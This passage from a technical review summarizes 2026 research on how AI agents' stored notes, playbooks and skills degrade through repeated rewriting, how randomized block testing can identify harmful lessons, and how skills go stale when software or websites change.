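The fall from 100% to 52.6% probably overstates the damage. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% with streamed notes and 70.0% with notes from a single update. Even the single-update average is far below 100%, perhaps partly because the researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved once and might not solve again. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, chosen because GPT-5.4 solved each at least half the time, it averaged 58.5% with no store. The 14-point gap between the two kinds of notes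 is a better measure of the harm from streaming, and it is too large to be explained by chance.

After one pass, the notes had made GPT-5.4 more reliable on most of the 33 puzzles but unable to solve the rest. Its average, still 55.1%, did not show this change. It failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. After ten passes, it never solved 13 of the puzzles, and its average was 38.5%.

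### Recent models that manage their own stores

Zhang and colleagues tested four recent models in OpenCode, a general programming agent, where the models could inspect, revise and delete entries. The declines of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 mentioned earlier come from this test. The table shows the share of 50 test puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | No store | Best moment | Step of best moment | After 400 steps |
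|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. However, each model's best score is the highest of several noisy scores, so luck inflates it and some later decline is almost inevitable. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 11 fewer puzzles at the end than at their best, which is probably more than luck. Claude solved five fewer and GPT-5.5 six fewer, and luck could more easily explain those drops.

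Comparing the final stores with no store avoids this bias. Together, the four models solved 84 of 200 puzzles with no store and 78 with their stores after 400 steps. By then the notes had no clear overall effect, although they had helped considerably earlier.

The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, including ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet. Each declined from its best score in at least one setting, but those declines have the same bias.

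### Which part of an update does the damage?

An update can go wrong in three ways. The model may leave out something important when it first summarizes a record. Flaws in its older entries may distort how it interprets new records. It may also damage existing entries by editing them. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could see or change as it worked through the same puzzles, with an update after each one.

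| What the model could do | Test puzzles solved after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the older ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the older ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

With no store, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6%, so even the rewritten notes left it slightly better off.

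Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting entries in place does the most damage, but their figures don't support that ranking. Forbidding edits gained 6.8 points, while hiding the older entries gained another 20. The smaller gain is also uncertain, because the unrestricted version's 43.2% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and the researchers give no standard deviation for the three restricted versions.

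Hiding the older entries isn't a reliable fix either. When the model updated its notes after every eight puzzles, it solved 56.0% halfway through with the older entries hidden and 58.0% with them visible. Because it couldn't see what it had already written when the entries were hidden, it stored almost five times as many, and they eventually no longer fit in its context.

The most consistent improvement came from letting the model add and delete entries but not edit them. With an update after every puzzle, it solved 64.0% of the puzzles this way, compared with 43.2% when it could rewrite its notes. With an update after every eight puzzles, it solved 66.0%, compared with 47.8%. Fewer, larger updates also helped. When the model could rewrite its notes but updated them only after every 32 puzzles, it solved 59.0%.

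The figure for raw records needs qualifying because they contained the correct program for each puzzle. When the records instead explained the solutions in ordinary language, GPT-5.4 solved 70.4%, about the same as with the best set of lessons. Summarizing each record once may therefore have done little harm beyond removing the code, and most of the damage seems to have come from later updates.

### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow lessons

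The researchers also read the stores to find what was wrong with the entries. Some entries combined tasks that had no method in common. One began with a correct instruction to keep only the objects inside a frame, but then added a step: find an object of the same shape outside the frame and use its color to mark the center of the object inside. The model had taken the search for matching shapes from one family of puzzles and the colored marks from another, a combination that none of the six families involved.

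GPT-5.4 could tell the six families apart, given time. When it was free to keep raw records, it eventually stored examples of all six, although this took 568 puzzles. But when it had to write lessons from each batch of eight puzzles, it often merged different families.

Other entries lost the conditions under which they applied. In an ALFWorld experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote ten entries from 768 successful trajectories, and a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, then updated them 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries opened with advice to always light the target with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks required the agent to examine something under a lamp. The store had also lost the useful tip that an agent can cool an object without first putting it inside the fridge.

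Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of the 48 tasks with the original ten entries, 22 with the final store, and 19 with no store. Because a weaker model did all the updating, this case shows that a good store can degrade, but not how quickly it would have degraded if GPT-5.4 had done the updating.

Notes about people can also lose their qualifiers. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a note in which a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. On questions that depended on a note, replacing the correct version with a distorted one raised three models' failure rates by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing the note raised them by 93 to 99.5 points.

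Repeated consolidation can also work as intended. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a single run with another ALFWorld store, in which an instruction about the desk lamp survived repeated updates and gained support from new tasks, while the details of individual tasks faded.

Some lessons were too narrow. For ALFWorld tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, ACE wrote an entry that required a vase to be on a desk and ended with the command to take the vase from the desk. The entry is useless when the object is a CD on a shelf. In the puzzle experiments, a store built from a single family of puzzles still worked on the exact puzzles it covered, but the agent's success rate fell sharply on simple variations. Repeated rewriting could also make an entry too vague. After a model rewrote its notes on "recolor the largest object" 50 times, they no longer mentioned size.

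### Interference between tasks

A lesson can help with one task and harm another, as LASSY's lemmas can. Zhang and colleagues ran an agent on 15 kinds of ScienceWorld tasks, such as growing a plant and measuring a melting point. One version started new notes for each kind. The other consolidated all its notes so far into a shared store, and its total score was 203 points lower. The researchers also used a model to rate the entries. By those ratings, overgeneralized entries accumulated about five times as fast in the shared store as in the separate notes, and useless ones about twenty times as fast.

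Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, found similar problems in programming. For example, an agent might apply a file-writing routine for the language R to a C++ project, or trust its own quick check and miss part of the specification. But on average, lessons from other kinds of programming tasks helped, and they helped more when the collection of lessons was larger and more varied.

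Unlike the shared ScienceWorld store, this collection kept each lesson separate, and the agent received only three at a time. Interference may therefore come mainly from merging lessons or supplying them all at once, rather than from storing them together.

### Ruling out the length of the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested whether longer prompts caused the decline by filling the prompt with unsolved puzzles. Going from 400 puzzles to 3,200 lengthened the prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, but GPT-5.5's success rate fell only from 44.2% to 42.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

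This test compares a long prompt with a longer one, so it can't rule out harm from the first 99,000 tokens. In the separate ten-run experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of the puzzles with no store, about ten percentage points more than with the smaller amount of padding.

Stores that shrank are better evidence that length isn't the main cause. In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5 nano merged 50 entries totaling 48,506 characters into a single entry of 1,960 characters. Qwen3.5-27B then solved 24 of the 48 tasks, down from 37, even though its prompt was much shorter. It still did better than with no store, and GPT-5 nano began to rebuild the notes at the next update.

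The researchers also used GEPA to search for better instructions for an agent with damaged puzzle notes. The agent's success rate rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt instructed the agent to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the agent's own reasoning.

### Task records or consolidated lessons?

If consolidation loses useful information, an agent might do better with the records of its earlier tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on ALFWorld, with four repetitions:

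| What the agent received | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| All task records | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| ACE's lessons | 75.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent Workflow Memory's lessons | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes | 57.1% | 48.2% |

The records were far better here, but a model had summarized each one. The experiment therefore supports keeping a separate account of each task rather than merging the accounts into general lessons. It doesn't show that an agent needs every command and line of output.

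The results on AppWorld were mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 68% of tasks with no store, 66% with all the records and 74% with ACE's lessons. Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% with no store, 73% with all the records and 65% with ACE's lessons.

Kim and colleagues found that general lessons helped an agent slightly more than records of commands and their output. The agent, which used GPT-5 mini, looked up three entries from other sets of programming tasks before it started. It solved 56.0% of tasks with lessons, 53.4% with records, and 52.3% with no stored entries. In one failure, the agent followed an old record too closely and reused a command that its software no longer accepted.

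The findings of the two studies may be compatible. An ALFWorld record often describes a task almost identical to the new one, so its details remain useful. Details change from one programming project to another, but habits such as checking the required output format still apply. But the difference between lessons and records in the programming study was only 2.6 points, so this explanation needs a direct test.

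### Letting the agent decide when to consolidate

Zhang and colleagues also let the agent choose whether to keep a record, delete it or turn it into a lesson. Across 400 steps on the puzzles, agents with this choice generally solved more than agents that had to write lessons at every step. The agents with the choice quickly filled the space for records and wrote few lessons.

The advantage seems to come more from the kept records than from the freedom to choose. Agents did at least as well when they could keep and delete records but couldn't write lessons. When they saw only their lessons, they did no better than with no store.

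Making consolidation optional did not consistently improve results in the ten-run repetition either. With an update after every puzzle, agents that could choose whether to consolidate solved 49.0% of puzzles, and agents that had to consolidate solved 43.2%. With eight puzzles per update, agents that could choose did worse, solving 39.8% compared with 47.8%. With 32, they solved 55.4% compared with 59.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

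### Thirty rewrites of an expert's skill

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied rewriting without new experience. They gave six models skills written by experts and asked them to find problems and improve the text. Each model rewrote its own previous version for 30 rounds, with no tasks, test results or other feedback. An agent running on the same model then used the skills.

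On SkillsBench, the average success rate fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7% after 30 rounds of rewriting. About half of the loss came in the first round. On average, the skills after 30 rounds were no more useful than having no skill on LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, and slightly worse than none on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations.

The researchers repeated the whole SkillsBench test 16 times with GPT-5.6-Luna, and the rewritten skills did worse every time.

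To find out what the rewrites lost, they asked each model to write its own version of the skill ten times from a one-sentence description of the topic. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and pieces of code, and had a model check which items appeared in the ten versions. After 30 rounds, the rewritten skills still contained 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten versions, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none and so came only from the expert.

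This resembles brevity bias, but the skills didn't have to get shorter to become generic, because the models had a target length.

To test whether losing the expert's items caused the lower scores, Guo and colleagues put lost items back. They first removed any altered versions so that the restored text wouldn't contradict the rest of the skill.

| Version of the skills | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
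|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After 30 rounds | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| With the lost items that only the expert had supplied | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| With the other lost items | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| With all lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Restoring text recovered much of the loss on all three tests, which is good evidence that missing content caused much of the decline. On SkillsBench, restoring the items that only the expert had supplied recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the others.

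But the rewrites had also lost more of these items on SkillsBench, about 1.8 times as many based on the loss rates that Guo and colleagues give. The larger recovery therefore doesn't prove that each restored item mattered more.

The researchers also tested the effect of deleting text from the original skills. Deleting the expert's distinctive items lowered the success rate by 4.6 points, while deleting an equal amount of other text raised it by 0.6 points. Each of the two models ran each task only once, and chance could explain the difference.

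The contrast was sharper with written policies for airline and retail service agents. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6% after the policies were rewritten. Restoring the lost items that none of the model's own versions contained raised it to 48.2%, but restoring the other lost items instead gave only 23.2%. GPT-6.1-Sol showed the same pattern, though there were only two policies.

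Guo and colleagues then left the expert's text unchanged, marked the items that the model hadn't written, and added an instruction for the agent to follow them closely. This raised the average success rate on SkillsBench by 4.8 points.

### Artificial streams and unchecked rewriting

Both experiments exaggerate repetition to make its effects easier to see. In one, a model rewrote the same skill 30 times without new information, and in the other, a model updated its notes ten times from the same 19 puzzles. Few owners would do either, so the rates of decline can't be used to predict how fast a store will degrade in ordinary use.

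But some of the harm appeared after one rewrite or one pass through the puzzles, and systems such as Dynamic Cheatsheet do update their notes after every task.

*AMBER* (2026) reports a related problem within single web tasks. When agents overwrote their notes at each step, only 25.6% of the notes still contained the website's error messages after two steps, and 0.8% after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their notes.

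The results apply most directly to rewriting that nobody checks. Guo and colleagues deliberately withheld feedback, and in the puzzle experiments new notes replaced the old ones without having to pass a test. A system such as GEPA, which tests revisions before accepting them, could reject many harmful changes.

### Stores that the agent reads in full

Zhang and colleagues put every entry into the prompt, so their figures apply more directly to playbooks than to skill libraries.

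Showing fewer entries can help some models. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a system at IBM that learns short lessons from AppWorld tasks. The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9% of test tasks with no lessons, 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons and 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with all 191 of its lessons.

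However, selecting the right entry can't restore details it has already lost. The LogicBench and MedCalc-Bench agents received exactly the skill meant for each question but still did worse after the rewrites.

### Raw records cannot grow forever

Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping every record isn't a permanent solution, because the records eventually outgrow the context and old ones may contradict new ones. *MoM* (2026) reports a test on long streams of facts in which later facts replace earlier ones. A model limited to the latest 16,000 tokens could read about 5% of a 262,000-token history and answered none of the simple questions correctly.

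Records may also stop helping before the space for them runs out. In one of the padding tests, Zhang and colleagues gave 400 puzzles with their solutions, about 250,000 tokens in all, to GPT-5.4. It solved 43.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 76.6% in their main experiment with raw records. They don't explain the difference.

Merging only duplicate lessons is a compromise between keeping every lesson and summarizing them. Jayaram and colleagues found that several tasks often produced nearly the same lesson, and that the copies crowded out other advice when an agent looked up the closest matches. They had a model merge two lessons only if following one was equivalent to following the other. This reduced 290 lessons to 191 and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 79.8% to 89.3%. A summary with 12 rules raised it by only 2.9 points. Of the 191 lessons, 144 each came from only one task,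 and a summary could easily leave them out. But the system built these lessons once from a fixed set of records, so the result doesn't show whether they would survive hundreds of updates.

Another option is to keep the records outside the prompt and periodically rebuild the notes from them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses this approach, citing the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Each rebuild starts from the original evidence, so errors in one version of the notes don't carry over into the next. The author has no comparative evidence that this works better than updating the notes in place.

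## Randomized tests of which notes help and which harm

Rewriting can damage useful notes, but some notes are harmful when first written. In the first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, skills supplied by people raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that models wrote for themselves brought no gain. This result seems to show that agents generally write poor notes.

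### Skills written before any experience

Li and colleagues tested model-written skills with five combinations of model and agent software. On average, agents scored 1.3 points lower with these skills than with none. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.6 points for GPT-5.2 to a gain of 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

As in the later version of SkillsBench, the agent wrote one to five skills for each task before attempting it. No skills carried over to the next task, so the result concerns the quality of individual skills, not the growth of a library. In *Library Drift*, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as a symptom of skills accumulating unchecked.

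The comparison also favored the human-supplied skills. Li and colleagues took those skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks that the skills didn't make much easier. They didn't select the models' skills in either way.

In the later version, where model-written skills did more harm, Li and colleagues read a few of the records to see why. In 10 of the 12 they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so bad advice can't explain those failures. In a Claude Code run, writing the skill took up the time the agent needed for the task. Some skills were also poor, such as one whose checks were too loose to catch its own implausible results.

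*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports a similar comparison on financial tasks. Agents scored 0.371 with documents they had just written and 0.422 with documents tested in advance. In a smaller follow-up, agents scored 0.039 higher with their own documents than with none. These agents also wrote their documents during the task, so the experiment doesn't cover skills that an agent keeps and corrects over many tasks.

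### One procedure, very different playbooks

Pham and colleagues had agents build playbooks from experience using two methods. ACE adds lessons one at a time, while Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites the whole playbook. They ran both methods with three open-weight models on AppWorld, WebShop and ALFWorld. For each combination of method, model and benchmark, they built three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders, then tested the finished playbooks on other tasks.

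The table shows some of the scores with ACE, out of 100. On AppWorld, the model that wrote the lessons received either just a pass-or-fail result for the whole task or the result of each check.

| Model and tasks | No playbook | First playbook | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld, each check | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
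| Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 47.7 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |

The three playbooks in the first row came from the same procedure, model and training tasks. Only the task order and the randomness in the model's output differed, yet their scores ranged from 30.0 to 82.5. The best one beat the no-store baseline by 4.1 points, which is within the five-point margin for run-to-run variation. The other two clearly did harm. The worst playbook overall, in the second row, scored 8.7, which Pham and colleagues report as a loss of 69.6 points.

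Of the 33 ACE playbooks, 13 raised the score by more than five points, 14 lowered it by more than five, and 6 changed it by five points or less. Results were consistent for some combinations of model and task, such as Gemma on WebShop. In three of the eleven combinations, some playbooks raised the score above the baseline and others lowered it. Dynamic Cheatsheet's results also varied. With Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop, one of its playbooks raised the score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by 14.0.

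An experiment that tests only one playbook per system can therefore be misleading, because a different task order might have reversed the result. The comparisons of memory systems in earlier sections have the same problem, unless the researchers repeated both the writing of the notes and the test.

### Smaller swings on the web

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found the same kind of instability in other systems, but with much smaller swings. They ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank three times each on three sets of web tasks, using GPT-5 mini. Adding a store increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On the 180 WebArena tasks that use GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart with no store and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. The largest gap was about 10 points, in a group of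 only 48 tasks.

Task order also mattered. WebArena's usual order starts with easier tasks, and in that order ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent scored 4.5 points lower with ReasoningBank than with no store.

A lucky early success could also affect later tasks. When a map site failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally right, so the agent saved the formula as a strategy. The earlier the formula entered the store, the more often the agent used it later. Other lessons recommended programming interfaces, although the agent could use only a browser.

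Ye and colleagues then gave the lesson-writing model the scoring criteria, the browser's error messages and a description of what the agent could do. In one shuffled order, this raised the agent's success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent reached without a store.

Part of the difference in size may come from how the two groups measured success. Ye and colleagues scored the agent on every task in the stream, including early ones, when it had few notes. Pham and colleagues tested only finished playbooks, after any bad lessons had accumulated.

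### A harmful rule with 123 helpful tags

ACE's reflector tags lessons as helpful or harmful after each attempt. Pham and colleagues compared these tags with the lessons' measured effects and found little connection.

Their main example is a rule that the agent should "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument" when calling `complete_task`, the command that ends every AppWorld task. Many AppWorld tasks only require an action, such as deleting some songs, and giving an answer makes them fail. With this and similar rules in the prompt, Qwen3.8-27B gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of such tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The reflector tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never tagged it as harmful.

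Pham and colleagues tested the rule only as part of a group of 14 related lessons. The agent succeeded in 25.0% of attempts with the group in its prompt and 53.9% without it. After allowing for differences between tasks, they estimated that the group lowered the success rate by 31.8 percentage points.

To see why the reflector missed this, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with the rule and succeeds on 25, but would have succeeded on about 54 without it. The rule looks helpful in the successes because the agent followed it, and in each failure the agent made other choices that could also be to blame. Even a perfect reader of these records would have to guess how the agent would have done without the rule, because ACE puts the whole playbook into every prompt.

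When the reflector was shown which checks had failed, it did not write such a rule. But two of the three playbooks that Qwen3.8-27B wrote with this feedback still did harm, as the first row of the table shows.

Across 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effects was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The tags were sometimes right. Qwen3.5-9B wrote a harmful group of WebShop lessons that its reflector tagged harmful 586 times and helpful 133 times, but ACE kept the group because it never removes a lesson.

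Pruning by tags hardly helped either. Pham and colleagues cut each ACE playbook to 40% of its length, keeping the lessons with the largest share of helpful tags. The average score was 50.9, the same as when they kept lessons at random and slightly below the 51.2 for the whole playbook.

Whether a task succeeds is also a poor guide to whether a note helped. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 recorded attempts at software repairs by agents with stored notes. A model read each record and judged whether the agent had used a note and with what effect. The agent failed in 23.2% of the attempts in which a note was judged helpful, and succeeded in 5 of the 16 in which one was judged harmful. Most notes were irrelevant to the task, and agents left more than half of the relevant ones unused. Overall success stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate with no notes. The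 model's judgments have the same limit as ACE's tags, since it had no matching attempts without the note for comparison.

### Including lessons at random

Pham and colleagues' remedy is to create the missing comparison. Their method, Randomized Block Curation, works on finished playbooks and uses practice tasks that are separate from both the training tasks and the final test:

1. Build three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders.
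2. Divide each playbook's lessons into eight blocks of related lessons by comparing their embeddings.
3. For every attempt at a practice task, flip a coin for each block, and put only the chosen blocks into the prompt.
4. Estimate each block's effect by comparing the agent's success with and without it.
5. Keep the blocks with positive estimates, best first, until they reach 40% of the playbook's original length.
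6. Run new attempts at the practice tasks with each of seven candidates: the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook. Use the one that scores highest.

Because coin flips decide which blocks each attempt includes, attempts with a block and attempts without it have, on average, the same mix of tasks and other blocks. If their success rates differ by more than chance would explain, the block must be the cause. Each attempt counts toward all eight comparisons, so a single round of attempts measures every block. Removing one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many attempts for the same precision.

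Each block's estimate is an average over the combinations of other blocks in the prompt. Suppose a block adds 10 points, but only when a second block is there to explain a term it uses. The second block is present half the time, so the first gets an estimate of 5 points. If two blocks give the same useful advice, each also gets an estimate of half what it would add alone, because it adds nothing when the other is present. Because these averages can make a selection of blocks look better or worse than it is, the last step tests each shortened playbook as a whole.

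The last step needs new attempts because the earlier ones already influenced which blocks were kept. A block that got lucky in the first round is more likely to be kept, so the first-round scores of the kept blocks are too high on average.

### How much 400 attempts can show

Pham and colleagues show that the variance of each estimate is about 4σ²/n, where n is the number of attempts and σ² is the variance of the result on a given task. The 4 appears because each block is present in about half the attempts, and the estimate is the difference between two averages:

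```
variance = σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n
```

For a task that the agent passes half the time, σ² is 0.25. With 400 attempts, the standard error is then:

```
√(4 × 0.25 / 400) = √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 points
```

A 95% interval extends about 10 points on either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to detect a block that lowers performance by 31.8 points, but not one that lowers it by 3. A block that really adds 2 points would get a negative estimate about a third of the time, and the method would then drop it.

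The method measures blocks of lessons because most single lessons probably have effects too small to detect. The disadvantage is that removing a bad block also removes any good lessons in it.

The researchers used 600 or 684 attempts per playbook, which gives a standard error of at most about 4 points. The error is smaller if the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, because the method compares results within each task. The researchers estimated that doubling or quadrupling the number of attempts would have improved the final choice very little.

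### Most of the gain came from choosing a playbook

The table shows average scores over the 19 combinations of memory system, model and type of task.

| What the agent received | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the system's own tags or counts | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| The best blocks of one playbook | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
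| The best of three whole playbooks and none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| The full method | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

The full method scored 11.4 points higher than using a whole playbook without testing it, but nearly all of that gain was possible without randomizing any lessons. Building three playbooks, testing each one and an empty prompt on practice tasks, and keeping whichever scored highest would have scored 66.4. Selecting blocks added half a point on average, and nothing for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

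Selecting blocks helped more when every playbook was bad. On WebShop, all three of Qwen3.5-9B's ACE playbooks hurt performance, so choosing among them meant using none, which scored 43.8. Using only the best blocks of one playbook scored 49.6. In another case, Qwen3.8-27B scored 31.2 with a whole AppWorld playbook, 81.0 with the 8% of it that the method kept, and 78.4 with no playbook. Most of the recovery therefore came from removing harmful lessons rather than finding valuable ones.

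Pham and colleagues also tried combining the lessons from all three playbooks before selecting blocks. In a trial on four combinations, this scored 41.1, while using either the best whole playbook or none scored 45.2. Some lessons may work well only alongside others from the same playbook.

### Longer playbooks were not always worse

To test the effect of growth, the researchers built new ACE playbooks for nine of the combinations, using up to ten passes through the training tasks instead of five. Some of these playbooks ended up more than twice the usual length.

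In Pham and colleagues' results, the longer playbooks averaged 58.5 across all nine combinations and the standard ones 52.7, with the longer ones scoring higher in five combinations and lower in four. Two of the lower scores look like harm from growth. On AppWorld with the result of each check, Qwen3.8-27B scored 46.6 with the longer playbooks, 57.1 with the standard ones and 78.4 with none. Qwen3.5-9B scored 17.7 with the longer playbooks, 22.4 with the standard ones and 19.8 with none. The longer playbooks were new ones rather than extensions of the old, so differences between writing runs could hide a moderate effect of length in either direction.

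Selecting blocks helped more with longer playbooks. The full method averaged 70.8, compared with 67.7 for the best whole playbook or none. For Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld with the result of each check, it scored 84.9, compared with 78.4. A longer playbook may therefore contain more good advice even when it does harm as a whole, which would make testing its parts more worthwhile.

### What the method requires

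Randomized tests require a way to tell whether each practice task succeeded. Pham and colleagues tried having a model judge success on AppWorld, with several prompts and with a different model as the judge. The resulting selections failed for both Qwen models when the playbooks came from pass-or-fail feedback. A program can check whether an agent bought the right product or passed a software test, but there may be no such check for a report or a piece of advice.

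The full method also requires a lot of preparation. On AppWorld, it took about 4,600 attempts, compared with 450 to build one playbook and about 2,000 to choose among three whole playbooks and no playbook. Averaged over the ACE experiments, the full method used 348 million more tokens in preparation than choosing a whole playbook, but its shorter prompts saved about 28,000 tokens on each later task. If all tokens cost the same, it would take about 12,400 tasks to make up the difference.

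The practice tasks have to resemble the agent's later work. With ACE, the chosen playbook never scored more than 0.8 points below the baseline, but with Dynamic Cheatsheet it scored 4.5 points below for Qwen3.5-9B on AppWorld and 7.1 below for Gemma. AppWorld's practice tasks came from a different set than its test tasks. When the researchers used half of the test tasks to choose playbooks and the other half to score them, the average for Dynamic Cheatsheet rose by 2.2 points and most of the losses on AppWorld disappeared.

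A stable mix of tasks matters for the same reason. If a firm's agent moves from tasks that need no answer to tasks that do, a rule to always give an answer could become useful, and the old estimate would be wrong. Pham and colleagues also stopped adding lessons before they ran the test. An agent that writes new lessons every day would have to repeat it, a case Pham and colleagues leave to later work.

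### Entries that the agent has to look up

Skill libraries pose another problem, because an agent may not open every skill in its library. If the search never returns a particular skill, adding or removing that skill makes no difference to the agent's success. An experiment that randomizes only the library's contents would then estimate the skill's effect as zero, even if the skill would help whenever the agent read it.

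*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) proposes randomizing part of what the agent reads. The search still fills most of the places in the context, but a few go to entries drawn at random, with known probabilities, from a chosen pool. This gives a fair comparison even for entries the search would have missed, and it can distinguish a worthless entry from a good one with a poor description.

In the experiment, each entry appeared in a reserved place only five or six times. If each result were a pass or a fail, the standard error for one entry would be about 20 percentage points. An owner would need far more trials to judge entries one at a time, or similar entries would have to share their results, as the lessons in Pham and colleagues' blocks do.

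## Experiments in which the environment changes

An entry that has passed a careful test can still become harmful if the software, websites or facts it describes change. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points out that this can happen without any edit to the skill, and that an attacker could cause it by altering the conditions the skill relies on.

In these experiments, researchers change an agent's environment but leave its stored skills and notes alone. Lessons can also interfere with one another when the environment stays the same, as in the ScienceWorld experiment, so the clearest tests keep the tasks the same and change only the environment.

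### A command that still runs

An invented case shows how a correct procedure can fail without an error. A skill for exporting invoices uses a program that normally exports 50 rows. In version 1, adding the option `--all` exports every row. In version 2, the developers rename this option `--all-rows` and use `--all` to include canceled invoices. For a month with 120 invoices, none of them canceled, the results are:

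```
Version 1:  invoices export --month 3 --all        120 rows
Version 2:  invoices export --month 3 --all         50 rows
Version 2:  invoices export --month 3 --all-rows   120 rows
```

The old command still produces a valid file without an error message. The skill's description still matches the task, so the agent opens the skill as before. An agent without the skill would probably read the program's help text and find `--all-rows`. The skill does harm by making that step seem unnecessary.

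If the developers had removed `--all`, the program would have rejected the command. The agent could then have read the help text and finished the export with only a short delay. A changed fact may be even harder to detect than a changed command, because a note with a customer's old address looks just like one with the current address.

Wrong instructions sometimes cause obvious errors. Yohannan (2026) describes a review of the setup instructions at CircleCI, a software company, in *Agents will find your docs. Have you checked if they're still right?* Claude used the company's plugin unprompted and sent Yohannan to a web address that didn't exist. In the same session, CircleCI's command-line tool had simply offered a list of organizations to choose from.

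### Useful skills that became harmful

In *When Agent Skills Go Stale*, Soatto (2026) compared agents before and after changes to their environment, in four task settings and with two models. In the worst cases, skills that had helped before a change later lowered performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with having no skill, or raised the cost of a task by nearly 40%. In other cases, agents succeeded as often as before, but the skill saved them less work. The effect depended on which details were out of date and how well the agent could compensate by looking at its current surroundings.

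*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) reports a similar loss when agents learned skills in a clean environment and then worked in one with misleading material. Agents without skills did about as well as before. For agents with skills, one kind of misleading material made 11 results worse and 1 better, and another made 10 worse and 1 better. In one run, the agent finished in 13 steps instead of 21 because it relied on an assumption that a file in the new environment contradicted. A shorter run therefore does not always mean that a skill is working.

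A skill can fail after the environment changes even though its stored procedure is still correct. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested learned skills on 355 tasks in GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing software WordPress. The researchers kept each task's goal and success test the same, but switched to another version or theme of the site, altered the structure of its pages, or added pop-ups that blocked the agent's clicks. Agents then succeeded less often, took more steps and had more skills fail, and the pop-ups did the most damage. Rewriting a skill is the wrong fix for a pop-up, because the procedure itself isn't wrong. The researchers instead left the library unchanged and had the agent choose among actions that the current page allowed.

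### Repairing only what conflicts

When part of an entry is out of date, deleting the whole entry also loses the parts that are still correct. Soatto proposes selective maintenance, which works without any description of what changed:

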